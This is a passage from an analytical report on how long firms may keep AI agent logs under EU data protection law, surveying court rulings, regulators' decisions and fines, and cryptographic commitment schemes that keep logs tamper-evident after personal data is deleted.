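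Each of the 400 customers in the office leak could therefore ask when and why the agent opened their record. OpenTelemetry's tool-call entry would give the date, but a purpose such as "handling a billing complaint" has to come from the task or the person who delegated it. The firm has less reason to withhold which agent opened the record, since software has no privacy to protect, but the name of the employee who set the task would presumably be treated as it was in *Pankki S*.

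The judgment does not oblige an organisation to create logs or to keep them for any set period. The bank still held its 2013 log data when the request arrived more than four years later. This helped the customer, but it also meant the bank had kept records of its employees' activity all that time.

### Against blanket retention

Other European judgments concern keeping too much data. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that made telecoms companies keep data on their customers' calls, messages and locations for six months to two years for police use. The directive excluded the content of communications, but the court found that the metadata could still reveal people's habits, movements and relationships. It objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime, and did not adequately limit access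 to the data.

Some countries kept similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), which concerned those of Sweden and the United Kingdom, the court ruled that a country may not require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. A country may require targeted retention to fight serious crime if the law limits the types of data, the people affected and the retention period to what is strictly necessary.

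Later judgments explained which kinds of retention are still allowed. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed general retention for a limited time during a serious threat to national security, and targeted retention based on particular people or places. It also allowed authorities to order telecoms companies to preserve data they already hold, a measure often called a quick freeze. *SpaceNet* (2022) rejected a German law because it covered almost everyone, even though it required location data to be kept for only four weeks and other traffic data for ten.

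### Do these rulings support triggers?

A quick freeze resembles a triggered save from a rolling buffer, except that an official order starts it. The court's objection to keeping data about people with no link to the purpose also applies to the office log, since nearly all of the log comes from tasks in which nothing went wrong.

However, these rulings all concern retention that a state required, mainly so that its police or intelligence services could search the data. The court was interpreting EU rules on the confidentiality of electronic communications together with the right to privacy. The office firm keeps its own records of its own agent, and a customer who dislikes this can perhaps use another firm. A record of a person's dealings with one business also reveals less about her than her phone company's records of where she goes and whom she calls.

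Targeted police retention can focus on a suspect or a district, whereas the firm's triggers select types of action, such as a bulk export or a large payment. This is an advantage for privacy, because nobody has to be a suspect before the log keeps evidence. But the court has not said whether choosing records by event would satisfy its test, and *SpaceNet* suggests that a buffer is not acceptable just because it is short.

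The rulings therefore support the general idea that possible future usefulness does not justify keeping everyone's data. They don't show that the GDPR requires triggers, and they give no figure for a private buffer. A firm could comply without triggers if it could show it needed complete content for a certain time.

Rulings such as *Digital Rights Ireland* would matter directly if a government made every deployer or model host keep the content of all agent tasks for the police or a regulator. The AI Act's six-month rule is much narrower because it covers only high-risk systems, gives way to data protection law and doesn't clearly require content to be kept. Lawmakers who wanted to extend it to the content of all agent tasks would have to explain why *Digital Rights Ireland* did not apply.

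### Authorities' guidance on agents

Data protection authorities began publishing their views on agents in 2026. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats logs as a second kind of memory alongside the one the agent uses for its work. It regards logs as a safeguard when they make actions traceable and deter abuse, but warns that they can also become excessive surveillance of users, leak, or be used to train models.

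The AEPD is particularly concerned about components that serve several purposes. If a firm uses one language model for refunds, recruitment and sick leave, the model's log collects prompts from all three. The AEPD recommends a "no log" policy for such shared components, under which the component records where a request came from and what type it was, but not its content. The firm can then record the content separately for each purpose, under rules specific to that purpose.

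This advice would make the office log easier to control, since the letter about an illness would not be in the same file as a billing dispute. But if the model host keeps no content, the firm's copy may be the only one, and investigators would have no other copy to compare it with to find out whether the firm had altered it.

In other parts of its guidance, the AEPD asks for extensive recording. To make agents traceable, it asks for logs of the information that reasoning processes handle, the sources they use, and the inputs and outputs of outside services. To make a decision repeatable, it suggests keeping the inputs, the intermediate data and the random settings. Elsewhere it advises collecting only what is essential for traceability and security, replacing users' identities with codes and setting expiry dates.

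A firm can follow all of these recommendations only if it distinguishes between kinds of tasks. Keeping everything needed to repeat a decision makes sense for a rejected loan application but would be excessive for a question about opening hours. The AEPD tells firms to set strict retention periods based on the type of data and the needs of each component, but it doesn't suggest specific lengths. It suggests alerts for events such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool, but doesn't propose using events to determine what to keep.

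The AEPD also insists that designers plan for people's rights to see, correct and erase their data in logs as well as in working memory. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports that in October the agency advised users not to give agents permanent authorisations and to review their agents' memory and history.

Guidance from other authorities is more tentative. France's CNIL and AI and Digital Council published an exploratory note on agents on 5 August 2026, which TrustArc (2026) classifies as non-binding good practice. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explored four possible futures for agents in January, in a report that is expressly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies for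 the whole EU. It announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, that it had been in contact with several of them about agents in recent weeks.

### A range, with some real conflicts

Within the EU, the duties to keep and to delete logs mostly leave a range of permitted retention periods. For a high-risk agent, the entries the AI Act requires must be kept for at least six months. The GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a basis for keeping them and as an exception to erasure. Content beyond those entries needs its own justification, and the firm may have to delete it much sooner. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, which is right for high-risk systems but gives the office firm no reason to adopt the same period.

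The limits are less definite for the office firm. At a minimum, security and breach notification require enough metadata to tell which records the agent opened, when, for whom and where it sent them. *I v Finland* also supports keeping this metadata. At most, the firm can keep content for as long as it can show that disputes and attacks usually take to surface. A thirty-day buffer with a few well-chosen triggers looks defensible on that basis, provided the firm deals with the health data in it. Keeping everyone's letters for a year does not look defensible, and neither does deleting within a week the record of which customers' records the agent sent outside the firm.

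The conflicts are sharper between legal systems. The GDPR's exceptions for legal obligations cover only obligations under the law of the EU and its member states. A broker in Frankfurt subject to the SEC's three-year rule therefore can't treat that rule as a legal obligation under Article 6. It has to argue that complying with the rule is a legitimate interest that outweighs its customers' privacy.

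Court orders can cause the same problem at short notice. In May 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including some from chats that users had deleted. The obligation to preserve new outputs ended that September. A firm that receives such an order must stop deleting the records it covers, but the order can't preserve letters that the firm deleted on schedule before the dispute began.

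## What data protection authorities have decided about logs

Neither the GDPR nor the court judgments specify how many days a private firm may keep a log. Data protection authorities do give numbers in their guidance and orders, so their decisions are the closest guide to how long is too long. The authorities have punished organisations both for keeping too much and for recording or checking too little. The decisions about keeping too much mostly protect employees from their employers, while the others mostly protect patients and customers from intruders and curious staff.

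### Twenty-one days in Italy, six months in France

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, set its best-known limit on keeping logs in a guideline on employees' email, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 6 giugno 2024* (2024). The guideline covers the records that mail servers create, such as sender, recipient, time, size and sometimes the subject line, but not the text of messages. The Garante had found during inspections that cloud mail services might collect these records about everyone by default, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 22 febbraio 2024* (2024) explains. An early version of the guideline let employers keep the records for seven days, and the Garante raised this to 21 after a public consultation.

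The Garante's 21-day limit on keeping email metadata comes from labour law. Under Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970, an employer needs a union agreement or official permission before using a tool that could monitor staff remotely. Tools that employees use to do their work are exempt. The Garante counts email metadata as part of the work tool only for as long as the mail system needs it to run and stay secure, normally no more than 21 days. An employer can keep it longer if it shows that its systems have special technical needs, or if it obtains the agreement or permission.

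Under this rule, the office firm's mail server would delete the record of the day 12 message on day 33, a week before anyone learned of the leak. The guideline presumably covers an employee's mailbox that the agent uses, but it is unclear whether it covers a mailbox that belongs only to an agent.

In 2021 CNIL, the French authority, published a recommendation on a different kind of log, which records who created, read, changed or deleted personal data in a system, and when. CNIL advises keeping these entries for six months to a year, which leaves time to discover misuse without building up a permanent record of employees' work. It accepts longer periods, generally up to three years, where an organisation can show a particular need, such as a high risk of misuse by insiders. It also advises organisations to analyse the entries as well as store them, and not to copy the personal data itself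 into the log. According to Data Protection Report's *Cybersecurity and personal data* (2026), CNIL's security guidance of April 2025 emphasised real-time logging and analysis of network traffic.

The Italian retention period applies to mail server records of who wrote to whom, and CNIL's applies to logs of who opened which file, so the two don't directly conflict. But the office agent's metadata record contains both kinds of information, and often names the employee who set the task.

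### Three records in Lombardy

The most useful Italian decision is Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025), because the Garante judged separately three kinds of record kept by one employer, the regional government of Lombardy. The Garante had inspected the regional government on its own initiative.

Lombardy kept email metadata for 90 days. Administrators could see full delivery details for the first week and download a less detailed report after that. Lombardy said it used the data to trace undelivered messages, and that Microsoft had set the 90-day period and did not let customers shorten it. The Garante held that keeping the data for so long served wider security purposes and therefore required a union agreement. Lombardy signed agreements during the investigation, and the Garante found the processing unlawful only up to the dates of signing. It did not order a shorter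 period.

The browsing logs were more contentious. Lombardy logged every website its employees visited, including failed attempts to open blocked sites, and kept the logs for 12 months. It argued that sophisticated attackers can hide in a network for months or years, and that analysts can detect them from small signs, such as connections at odd hours, only by looking at a long period. The argument for keeping complete agent logs is similar.

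Lombardy had taken unusual care to hide employees' identities. One supplier held the network address of each computer, another could match that address to a device, and a third knew which employee had the device. The Region combined these records only when a court asked or its systems detected a listed anomaly, which had not happened in the previous year. This is effectively a trigger, although it reveals an identity instead of preserving content.

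The Garante welcomed these measures but still found the logging disproportionate, because the system collected data about everyone in advance and kept it for a long time, and Lombardy could identify a person by asking its suppliers. The logs also captured private browsing, which Italian employers may not collect. The Garante ordered Lombardy to anonymise or delete the logs after 90 days, anonymise the failed attempts, encrypt employees' names, and check a whole office for the source of a problem before examining one person's computer.

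The Garante's decision didn't explain why 90 days would be enough against an attacker who hides for longer. The Garante referred to its experience with similar public bodies. Anonymised logs might still reveal a pattern of attack, but they would be less help in finding which employee's computer the attacker had used.

The third record consisted of employees' requests for technical help. Some dated from 2016 and were still in an old system when inspectors arrived. The published decision redacts the date a supplier deleted them, so the exact period is unknown, but it can't have been much more than nine years. Lombardy had kept the requests for as long as its contract with the supplier lasted, and the Garante found no adequate reason for that. For the replacement system, Lombardy cut the planned retention period from 78 months to 12, after which it would anonymise the requests, and the Garante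 let that stand.

DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees' email metadata privacy breach* (2025) breaks down the €50,000 total as €20,000 for the email metadata, €25,000 for the browsing logs and €5,000 for the help requests. The help requests drew the smallest fine although they were kept the longest, so retention length alone did not determine the amounts. These fines are easier to compare than most because they all fell on the same employer, whereas organisations usually differ in size and conduct. However, the sums are small, and the difference between €20,000 and €25,000 means little.

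### Five years of email

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 12 marzo 2026* (2026) describes a later case, which began when a former employee of the insurer ITAS Mutua asked for a copy of his mailbox. The company first went through the messages and blacked out parts of them. While investigating his complaint, the Garante learned that ITAS kept email backups for five years and browsing logs for 12 months.

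ITAS said it needed the backups because insurers are subject to supervision and legal claims can arrive years later. The Garante answered that a company should file the documents it needs in a proper document system, which is less intrusive than keeping everyone's correspondence. ITAS had not told employees about the backups, and its notices gave conflicting retention periods, one of them ten years after the end of employment.

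The company also argued that it did nothing with the backups except store them offline. The Garante rejected this argument because the GDPR counts storage as processing. The same reasoning would apply to an agent's rolling buffer, even if the buffer overwrites nearly everything before anyone reads it.

ITAS's internal rules listed several purposes for the browsing logs, including defending its legal rights. In the Garante's view, an organisation should keep a security log only as long as it needs to detect and contain incidents. The Garante considered that keeping the log for possible lawsuits went beyond that purpose and made it a means of monitoring staff. ITAS said it had never monitored anyone this way, but the Garante considered the possibility enough. The €50,000 fine also covers the mishandled request for the mailbox, so it is unclear how much of the fine relates to the logs.

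*Corporate email and employee rights*, by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, criticises the decision for treating backups and logs as monitoring tools without properly considering whether they are ordinary parts of an email system. If they are, the exemption for work tools might apply. The objection has some force, because hardly any employer can run email without backups, but it is less convincing for a five-year archive, which employees don't need for their daily work.

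The largest of these Italian fines, €460,000, went to the vehicle maker Piaggio. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 18 giugno 2026* (2026), the company kept backups of employees' email throughout their employment and for five years afterwards, and kept mail logs for six months. In November 2022, after internal reports of misconduct, it had a contractor search the mailboxes of two employees. It used at least 112 of their emails in disciplinary proceedings and dismissed both employees.

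Piaggio had consulted its data protection officer, documented how it weighed the employees' interests, and limited the search to chosen keywords and dates, but the Garante still ruled against it. The Garante cited Italian court rulings that allow an employer to run such checks only on data it acquires after a suspicion arises. Piaggio searched mail going back about two years before its suspicion arose, which it could do only because it had systematically kept everyone's mail without defining the purposes in advance.

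This is awkward for rolling buffers, which also hold earlier activity. If the office firm suspects that an employee told the agent to send out the customer records, and then reads that employee's earlier requests in the buffer, it does much the same thing as Piaggio did. The court rulings concern checks on employees, so they don't clearly prevent the firm from using the buffer to investigate the agent or an outside attacker. In Italy, the firm would be wise to specify in its union agreement who may read preserved content and for what purpose.

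Piaggio also told the Garante in January 2024 that nobody had opened the two mailboxes after it deactivated them in February 2023, but it had already deleted the access logs that could have confirmed this. The Garante did not hold the gap against the company. It welcomed Piaggio's decision to delete logs every 21 days in future, which will make such statements harder to check. CNIL's recommendation would have pointed towards keeping a record of who opened the mailboxes for at least six months. The two kinds of log need separate retention periods, but the decision does not clearly distinguish them.

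### Thirty-one days of scanner data

In its best-known decision on recording too much, CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's French warehouses, €32 million in December 2023. Employees use handheld scanners, and the company recorded each scan to measure speed, quality and idle time. One indicator flagged an employee who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.

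Amazon kept all this data for 31 days. CNIL accepted that managing a warehouse requires detailed information, but thought supervisors could rely on real-time data and weekly summaries. It also objected to three of the indicators. Amazon appealed, so the original decision shows CNIL's reasoning but not what the courts accept.

The same decision criticised Amazon for recording too little about who used its warehouse video system, although it kept very precise logs of its warehouse workers. Several people shared one account for the system, which made it hard to establish who had viewed the footage.

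In the table of cases, the letters after Article 5(1) stand for lawfulness and transparency (a), purpose limitation (b), data minimisation (c) and storage limitation (e). Article 13 requires organisations to inform people, Article 28 covers contracts with suppliers, Article 35 requires impact assessments, and Article 88 lets countries set stricter rules for employment.

| Record | Period | Stated purpose | Safeguards | Main GDPR articles | Result |
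|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardy, email metadata | 90 days | Tracing lost messages, security | Less detail after a week; no union agreement at first | 5(1)(a), 6, 35, 88 | €20,000; period unchanged |
| Lombardy, browsing logs | 12 months | Network security | Identities split among three suppliers | 5(1)(a), (c), (e), 6, 25, 35, 88 | €25,000; cut to 90 days |
| Lombardy, help requests | From 2016 until deletion | Managing a contract | Incomplete agreement with suppliers | 5(1)(e), 25, 28 | €5,000 |
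| ITAS, email backups | 5 years | Supervision, legal claims | Offline storage; staff not informed | 5(1)(a)–(c), (e), 13, 88 | €50,000 for the whole case |
| ITAS, browsing logs | 12 months | Running and protecting systems, legal defence | Access for authorised staff | 5(1)(a)–(c), (e), 88 | Part of the same fine |
| Piaggio, email backups | Employment plus 5 years | Several, none fixed in advance | Separate storage, keyword searches | 5(1)(a)–(c), (e), 6, 13, 88 | €460,000 for the whole case; no access to stored content |
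| Piaggio, mail logs | 6 months | Security | No union agreement | 5(1)(a)–(c), (e), 6, 13, 88 | Part of the same fine; company cut to 21 days |
| Amazon, scanner data | 31 days | Managing stock, quality and output | Supervisors saw full detail | 5(1)(c), 6 | €32 million, appealed |

### Logs that nobody read

In early 2024 attackers took over the accounts of advisers who work with France Travail, the French employment agency, and reached data on everyone who had registered there in the past 20 years. CNIL's *Data breach* (2026), a notice on the case, lists weak login checks, overly broad access rights, and logging inadequate for detecting abnormal behaviour. The agency had identified most of the necessary measures in its own impact assessments but had not put them in place.

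CNIL fined France Travail €5 million, half the maximum for a public body's security failure, and ordered it to show what it had corrected. France Travail (2026) announced that it would not contest the decision. CNIL closed the order on 23 September 2026 because the agency had complied, according to CNIL's *Sanctions*.

CNIL fined the telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile a total of €42 million in January 2026, after an intruder accessed data on 24 million subscriber contracts. CNIL's *Data breach* (2026) describes the companies' measures for detecting abnormal behaviour as ineffective. Free Mobile had also kept millions of items of subscriber data for too long. These were customer records, not logs, but the case shows that an organisation can keep too much data and still fail to notice a theft.

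In September 2026, CNIL fined Hôpital Privé de la Loire, a private hospital, €500,000 in a case that concerned logs only indirectly. An attacker used a single account to reach the records of 524,867 patients and explored the system for several days. CNIL's *Health data breach* (2026) faults the hospital for having no alerts and no means of detecting suspicious activity in real time or soon afterwards. It does not criticise how long the hospital kept its logs.

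IQVIA, a company that analyses health data, had connection logs but no way to examine them regularly. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) reports a €5 million fine in May for this and several other failings. CNIL had set the security requirements in its authorisations for the company's databases. IQVIA argued that its data was anonymous because codes replaced patients' names. CNIL disagreed because each code linked a patient's whole history, and the details could reveal who the patient was. An agent log that replaces a customer's name with a permanent code would face a similar objection.

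Two older Dutch cases show most clearly what it means to check a log. In 2018 it emerged that dozens of employees at the HagaZiekenhuis hospital in The Hague had opened a well-known patient's file without a medical reason. The hospital logged who opened files, but the Dutch authority fined it €460,000 in 2019 because it didn't check those logs regularly and didn't require a second login factor, such as a staff card. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000. In 2021 the authority fined the Amsterdam hospital OLVG €440,000 for similar failings.

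| Organisation | Finding about logs or detection | Other main findings | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France Travail | Logging inadequate for detecting abnormal behaviour | Weak login, broad access | GDPR Article 32 | €5 million; order closed |
| Free and Free Mobile | Ineffective detection | Weak login, incomplete notice to customers, old data at Free Mobile | GDPR Articles 32, 34 and 5(1)(e) | €42 million |
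| Hôpital Privé de la Loire | No prompt detection or alerts | Weak login, broad access, some people not informed | GDPR Articles 32 and 34 | €500,000 |
| IQVIA | No regular analysis of connection logs | Poor information to patients, obstacles to objecting | French Data Protection Act, GDPR Articles 14 and 25 | €5 million |
| Haga | No regular checks on who opened files | Weak login | GDPR Article 32 | €460,000, later €350,000 |
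| OLVG | Too few checks on who opened files | Weak login | GDPR Article 32 | €440,000 |

In its four notices, CNIL criticised organisations for what their logs covered or for not having a person or software check them in time. It did not fault any of them for deleting logs too soon. By that standard, the office firm's most serious problem would be that it did not notice the leak for 28 days. A longer buffer would help its investigators but would not address CNIL's criticism of the hospital.

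### Purpose, safeguards and length

Authorities may punish undefined purposes and missing safeguards more than long retention itself. Lombardy's email metadata case supports this best, because a union agreement resolved the problem without changing the retention period. The Garante also accepted 12 months' retention for Lombardy's new helpdesk system once Lombardy had a reason for it and planned to anonymise the requests afterwards. Piaggio had not defined any purposes in advance, and ITAS added lawsuits as a purpose for a log meant for security.

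The strongest evidence against the hypothesis is the decision on Lombardy's browsing logs. The purpose was clear, the safeguards were better than most employers would have, and a union agreement was in place by the time of the decision. The Garante still found a breach of storage limitation and cut the retention period by three quarters. Franco (2025), in *Garante privacy*, describes a similar case in which a municipality was fined €84,000 for unlawfully handling staff data and ordered to delete personal data from recorded browsing logs and update the procedures in an existing union agreement. Lombardy's old help requests are weaker evidence against the hypothesis. Lombardy had a purpose for keeping them, and the Garante objected mainly to how long it kept them, but it imposed its smallest fine for this breach.

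The Amazon case doesn't fit either side well, because the company had a definite purpose and kept the data for only a month, yet CNIL thought the records far too detailed. This suggests that the hypothesis omits the most important factor, how much a log reveals about identifiable people. A year of an employee's browsing can reveal an illness or a search for another job, while a year of help requests reveals little. Longer retention matters because it adds to what the log reveals, so the same retention period can be acceptable for one log and excessive for another.

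On this reading, a defined purpose and good safeguards are necessary, but they don't justify keeping a very revealing log for as long as a firm likes. That should worry a firm that plans to keep its agent's content records for a year, even behind strict access controls, because those records include people's letters and may reveal more than browsing logs do.

The size of the fines is poor evidence of how authorities view logging, because authorities also consider an organisation's finances, its cooperation and the number of people affected, and most of these fines cover several breaches. DLA Piper notes that public bodies have historically received lower fines than companies, so Lombardy's €50,000 fine probably understates what a business would pay. The orders are more informative because they show what the organisation had to change.

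### How far the record reaches

About a dozen cases from three countries can't establish a European rule. There are probably other cases about logs, because a search by type of violation could easily miss them. Enforcement Tracker's *Regione Lombardia*, for example, lists that fine, one of 3,059 in its database, under insufficient legal basis. Published decisions are also an uneven sample. Most of these cases began with a complaint or a breach, and an organisation that deletes its logs on time and reads them properly is unlikely to attract either. Authorities may have examined many such logs and closed the cases without publishing anything.

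The Italian decisions depend heavily on the Workers' Statute, so a German or Irish authority could reach a different result on the same facts. The parts that rest on Article 5 alone, such as the objection to keeping old help requests without a good reason, should carry over more easily to other countries.

None of these decisions concerns an AI agent's log. The closest to an AI case in CNIL's list is the Dutch authority's fine of nearly €825 million against Uber in August 2026, which concerned automated decisions about drivers. Anyone applying the log decisions to agents must therefore argue by analogy, and the analogy is closer for some people in the log than for others.

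The comparison with email metadata is closest for the employees who give the office agent its tasks. The Garante treats email metadata as potential monitoring because the system records it automatically, whatever the employee wants, and the employer still has it after the employee deletes the message. The same is true of an agent's log. An Italian employer should therefore expect to need a union agreement for the log, even if the agent itself counts as a work tool. Portolano Cavallo's objection would come up again, perhaps with more force, because an agent that can affect customers' money is hard to run responsibly without a log.

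The analogy is weaker for customers and strangers who write to the firm. No union negotiates for them, and the employment cases offer little guidance on how long a firm may keep their letters in a log. The French and Dutch security cases protect such people mainly by requiring the firm to detect misuse of their data. An authority that examined the leak of 400 customer records would have to decide for the first time whether the need to explain the leak justified keeping a month of other people's letters.

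## Keeping a log verifiable after deleting personal data

The GDPR's rule on storage limitation requires a firm to delete those letters eventually, but a tamper-evident log is designed to expose deletions. If the firm removed a customer's letter from the log, the entry's hash would no longer match, and an auditor could not tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

The log should store a commitment to the letter, never the letter itself. A commitment is a salted hash that ties the log to the letter's exact wording while the letter exists and reveals nothing once the letter is deleted. Messaging apps use the same kind of hash to hide keys in their public trees.

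### Storing and deleting one letter

Suppose that Lind, the customer who wanted €60 back for a course she missed while in hospital, writes to the firm on day 5. When the agent opens her email, the logging software takes these steps:

1. It generates a random 32-byte number, the *salt* *s*, and a random encryption key *k*. It uses both for this entry only.
2. It calculates the commitment *c* = *H*(*s*, *m*), where *m* is the text of the letter.
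3. It encrypts the letter and the salt with *k* and puts them in a content store, separate from the log.
4. It writes the metadata record to the log, with *c* as one of the fields. The Merkle tree covers this entry like any other.
5. It puts *k* in a key store on another machine, with a deletion date.

To check the letter, an auditor receives *m* and *s*, recalculates *c* and compares it with the value in the log. The hash prevents the firm from substituting a different letter.

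On day 35 the software destroys *k*, deletes the encrypted letter and salt, and appends an entry that records the deletion. It doesn't change the original entry, so every hash that depends on that entry still matches.

Destroying the key also makes hard-to-erase copies unreadable, such as those in old backups or on write-once storage, provided that no backup contains the key. The software should still delete the encrypted file wherever it can, since somebody may have copied the key earlier or may break the encryption later. Storage isn't an obstacle, because a salt and a key for each entry take up less than 4 MB a day.

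The keys have to be independent of one another. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the software calculates every event's key from one master secret, which is convenient for audits. But a firm that still has the master secret can recalculate any key it claims to have destroyed, and if it destroys the master secret, it loses every event.

### What the firm can still prove

| Question about the entry | Before deletion | After deletion |
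|---|---|---|
| Did the agent open an email at this time, in the task that ended with a €60 refund? | Log entry and inclusion proof | The same |
| Has anyone changed or moved the entry, or its neighbours? | Detectable | Detectable |
| Did the letter mention a hospital? | Letter and salt prove it | Lost |
| Is Lind's own copy the letter that the agent read? | Salt and commitment prove it | Lost, unless somebody kept the salt |
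| Why did the model think she might be exaggerating? | The reasoning trace may help | Lost |
| Did the firm delete the letter on time? | Not applicable | The log shows when the firm recorded a deletion, but not whether it kept another copy |

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, describes the same outcome for blockchains in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). It says that once a controller has deleted the data needed to identify someone, the remaining transaction "would have lost all its semantics", but people can still use it to verify the other transactions.

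Deletion also limits Lind's ability to challenge what the agent did. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that people should be able to contest an agent's consequential actions afterwards. After day 35, Lind can still show that the agent handled her request, but nobody can check a complaint about how it read her letter. The deletion date is therefore also a deadline for complaints about the agent's reasoning, and the firm should tell customers about it.

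The entry's metadata remains after the letter is deleted and needs its own deletion date. The firm can delete the metadata and still verify the tree by keeping only the hash of the whole entry. Metadata such as a time, a tool's name or a customer number is easy to guess, so each entry should contain a second salt that the software deletes along with the metadata. A year of these hashes takes up about 700 MB.

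### Guessing an unsalted hash

Although nobody can reverse a good hash function, anyone can hash a list of guesses and compare the results. If the log held a plain hash of Lind's email address, someone with the firm's list of 50,000 customers could hash every address and find the match in a fraction of a second.

Other details are hardly safer, even without a list. A nine-digit phone number has a billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can try them all in less than a second because it calculates more than ten billion hashes a second. Ten thousand first names and a hundred thousand surnames also make a billion combinations.

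With a 32-byte salt, the attacker must also guess the salt, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. The protection depends on keeping the salt secret and using it only once. If the firm used one salt for the whole log, Lind's address would produce the same hash in every entry, so a reader could follow her through the log without knowing her name. Destroying the salt for her entries would also destroy it for everyone else's.

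Sharif's draft format for agent logs doesn't address this problem. It includes an optional fingerprint of an action's full content, which is a plain hash, and recommends keeping this hash after the firm has erased everything else, on the grounds that nobody can reverse it to recover the data. That argument is reasonable for a long exchange with an unpredictable reasoning trace, but someone could guess a database search for the surname "Lind" that returned no results and check the guess against the hash. Even with a long letter, anyone who already has a copy can confirm that the firm's agent handled it.

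The draft also handles deletion differently, replacing the entry with a "tombstone" that gives the reason for deletion and preserves the original entry's hash, so that checking software accepts the mismatch. An administrator could exploit this by replacing the record of an embarrassing permission change with a tombstone that cites a privacy request. The deletion would be visible, but the tombstone would look the same as one for a real request. Leaving the original metadata in place and recording deletions as new entries makes this abuse harder.

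### Whether the remains are personal data

Under the EDPB's blockchain guidelines, the commitment is personal data as long as the firm still has the letter and the salt. The guidelines also state that encrypting personal data does not take it outside the GDPR.

The guidelines are worded more cautiously on what happens after deletion. If the firm destroys the salt, the hash "should not be linkable" to the original data, provided that the hash function is sound and nobody leaked the salt. If it destroys an encryption key, the encrypted data becomes unintelligible, at least until somebody breaks the algorithm. The guidelines do not classify such data as anonymous. There is good reason to treat the two cases differently, because an encrypted letter still contains the full text and a 32-byte hash is too short to contain it.

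The guidelines are most favourable to a "perfectly hiding" commitment, which they consider useless once the original data and the random value are gone. A salted hash isn't strictly perfectly hiding, because its secrecy relies on the hash function, but a *Pedersen commitment* is. It has the form *c* = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*, where *g* and *h* are public values in a suitable mathematical group, *m* is a number representing the letter and *r* is random. For every possible letter, exactly one *r* produces the same *c*, so even unlimited computing power could not identify the real letter.

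However, anyone who can work out how *h* relates to *g*, as a large quantum computer could, can open the commitment to a different letter. The log is meant to stop the firm from doing this. A salted hash with a good hash function therefore seems the better choice for agents, although its legal position is slightly weaker.

It's not entirely clear how far the guidelines support even this. They recommend a keyed hash as proof that data existed, but elsewhere advise against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain at all. The warning probably concerns hashes that somebody could still match to a person, but the guidelines don't explain the difference. Chains that one organisation runs for itself are also partly outside the guidelines' scope, though the EDPB says its measures could be useful for any of them. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* notes that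 very little changed between the April 2025 draft and the final version, so the public consultation did not resolve these points.

### One hash, several holders

Organisations other than the firm may hold parts of the log. On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on whether a coded record is personal data for somebody who can't decode it.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), Deloitte received 1,104 forms with a code in place of each name, and only the SRB could link the codes to people. Several of those people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

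According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, because the coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and it knew who they were then. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte, the recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does.

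A recipient must actually be unable to identify people. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that Deloitte must be unable to undo the coding or to identify people in other ways, such as cross-checking.

EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the ruling more generally. They are a draft, and Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), the Berlin authority that led the drafting, gave 30 October 2026 as the end of the consultation. On their approach, the office log would have a different status for different holders:

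- For the firm, the log is personal data, since the firm has the keys and the customer list.
- A cloud company that stores the encrypted letters on the firm's behalf also holds personal data, even without a key, because the draft judges such a company from its customer's perspective.
- An outside investigator who receives coded entries may hold personal data if the law gives them a way to obtain the customer list. A contract that forbids them to identify anyone doesn't settle the matter.
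- A time-stamping service receives only a root that covers thousands of entries. The draft doesn't discuss this case, but it is hard to see how the service could identify anyone.

The draft also warns that data can become identifiable again as techniques improve or other data leaks out. A firm that relies on destroyed salts should therefore review from time to time whether the remaining hashes could identify anyone, particularly if someone finds a weakness in its hash function.

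### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when coded data stops being personal for certain organisations.

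The part about later recipients goes further than the case law as the EDPB reads it. On that reading, passing data to somebody who can identify people makes it indirectly personal for the sender too. Even *Context Is Not a Loophole*, a blog post that defends judging identifiability by context, calls that part more challenging than the basic idea and says the proposed power raises constitutional questions. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition.

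The member states' negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition, so the Commission's version now looks unlikely to be adopted unchanged. The current law applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a text. The outcome matters more to outside auditors and witnesses than to the office firm, because the log would be personal data for the firm under either version.

### Four ways to limit what readers see

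Deletion protects people only once it happens. Until then, the firm can limit who learns what from the log.

| Measure | Protects | From whom | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms | Names in the metadata | Staff and recipients without the list of codes | The list leaks, or someone matches dates and amounts with other records |
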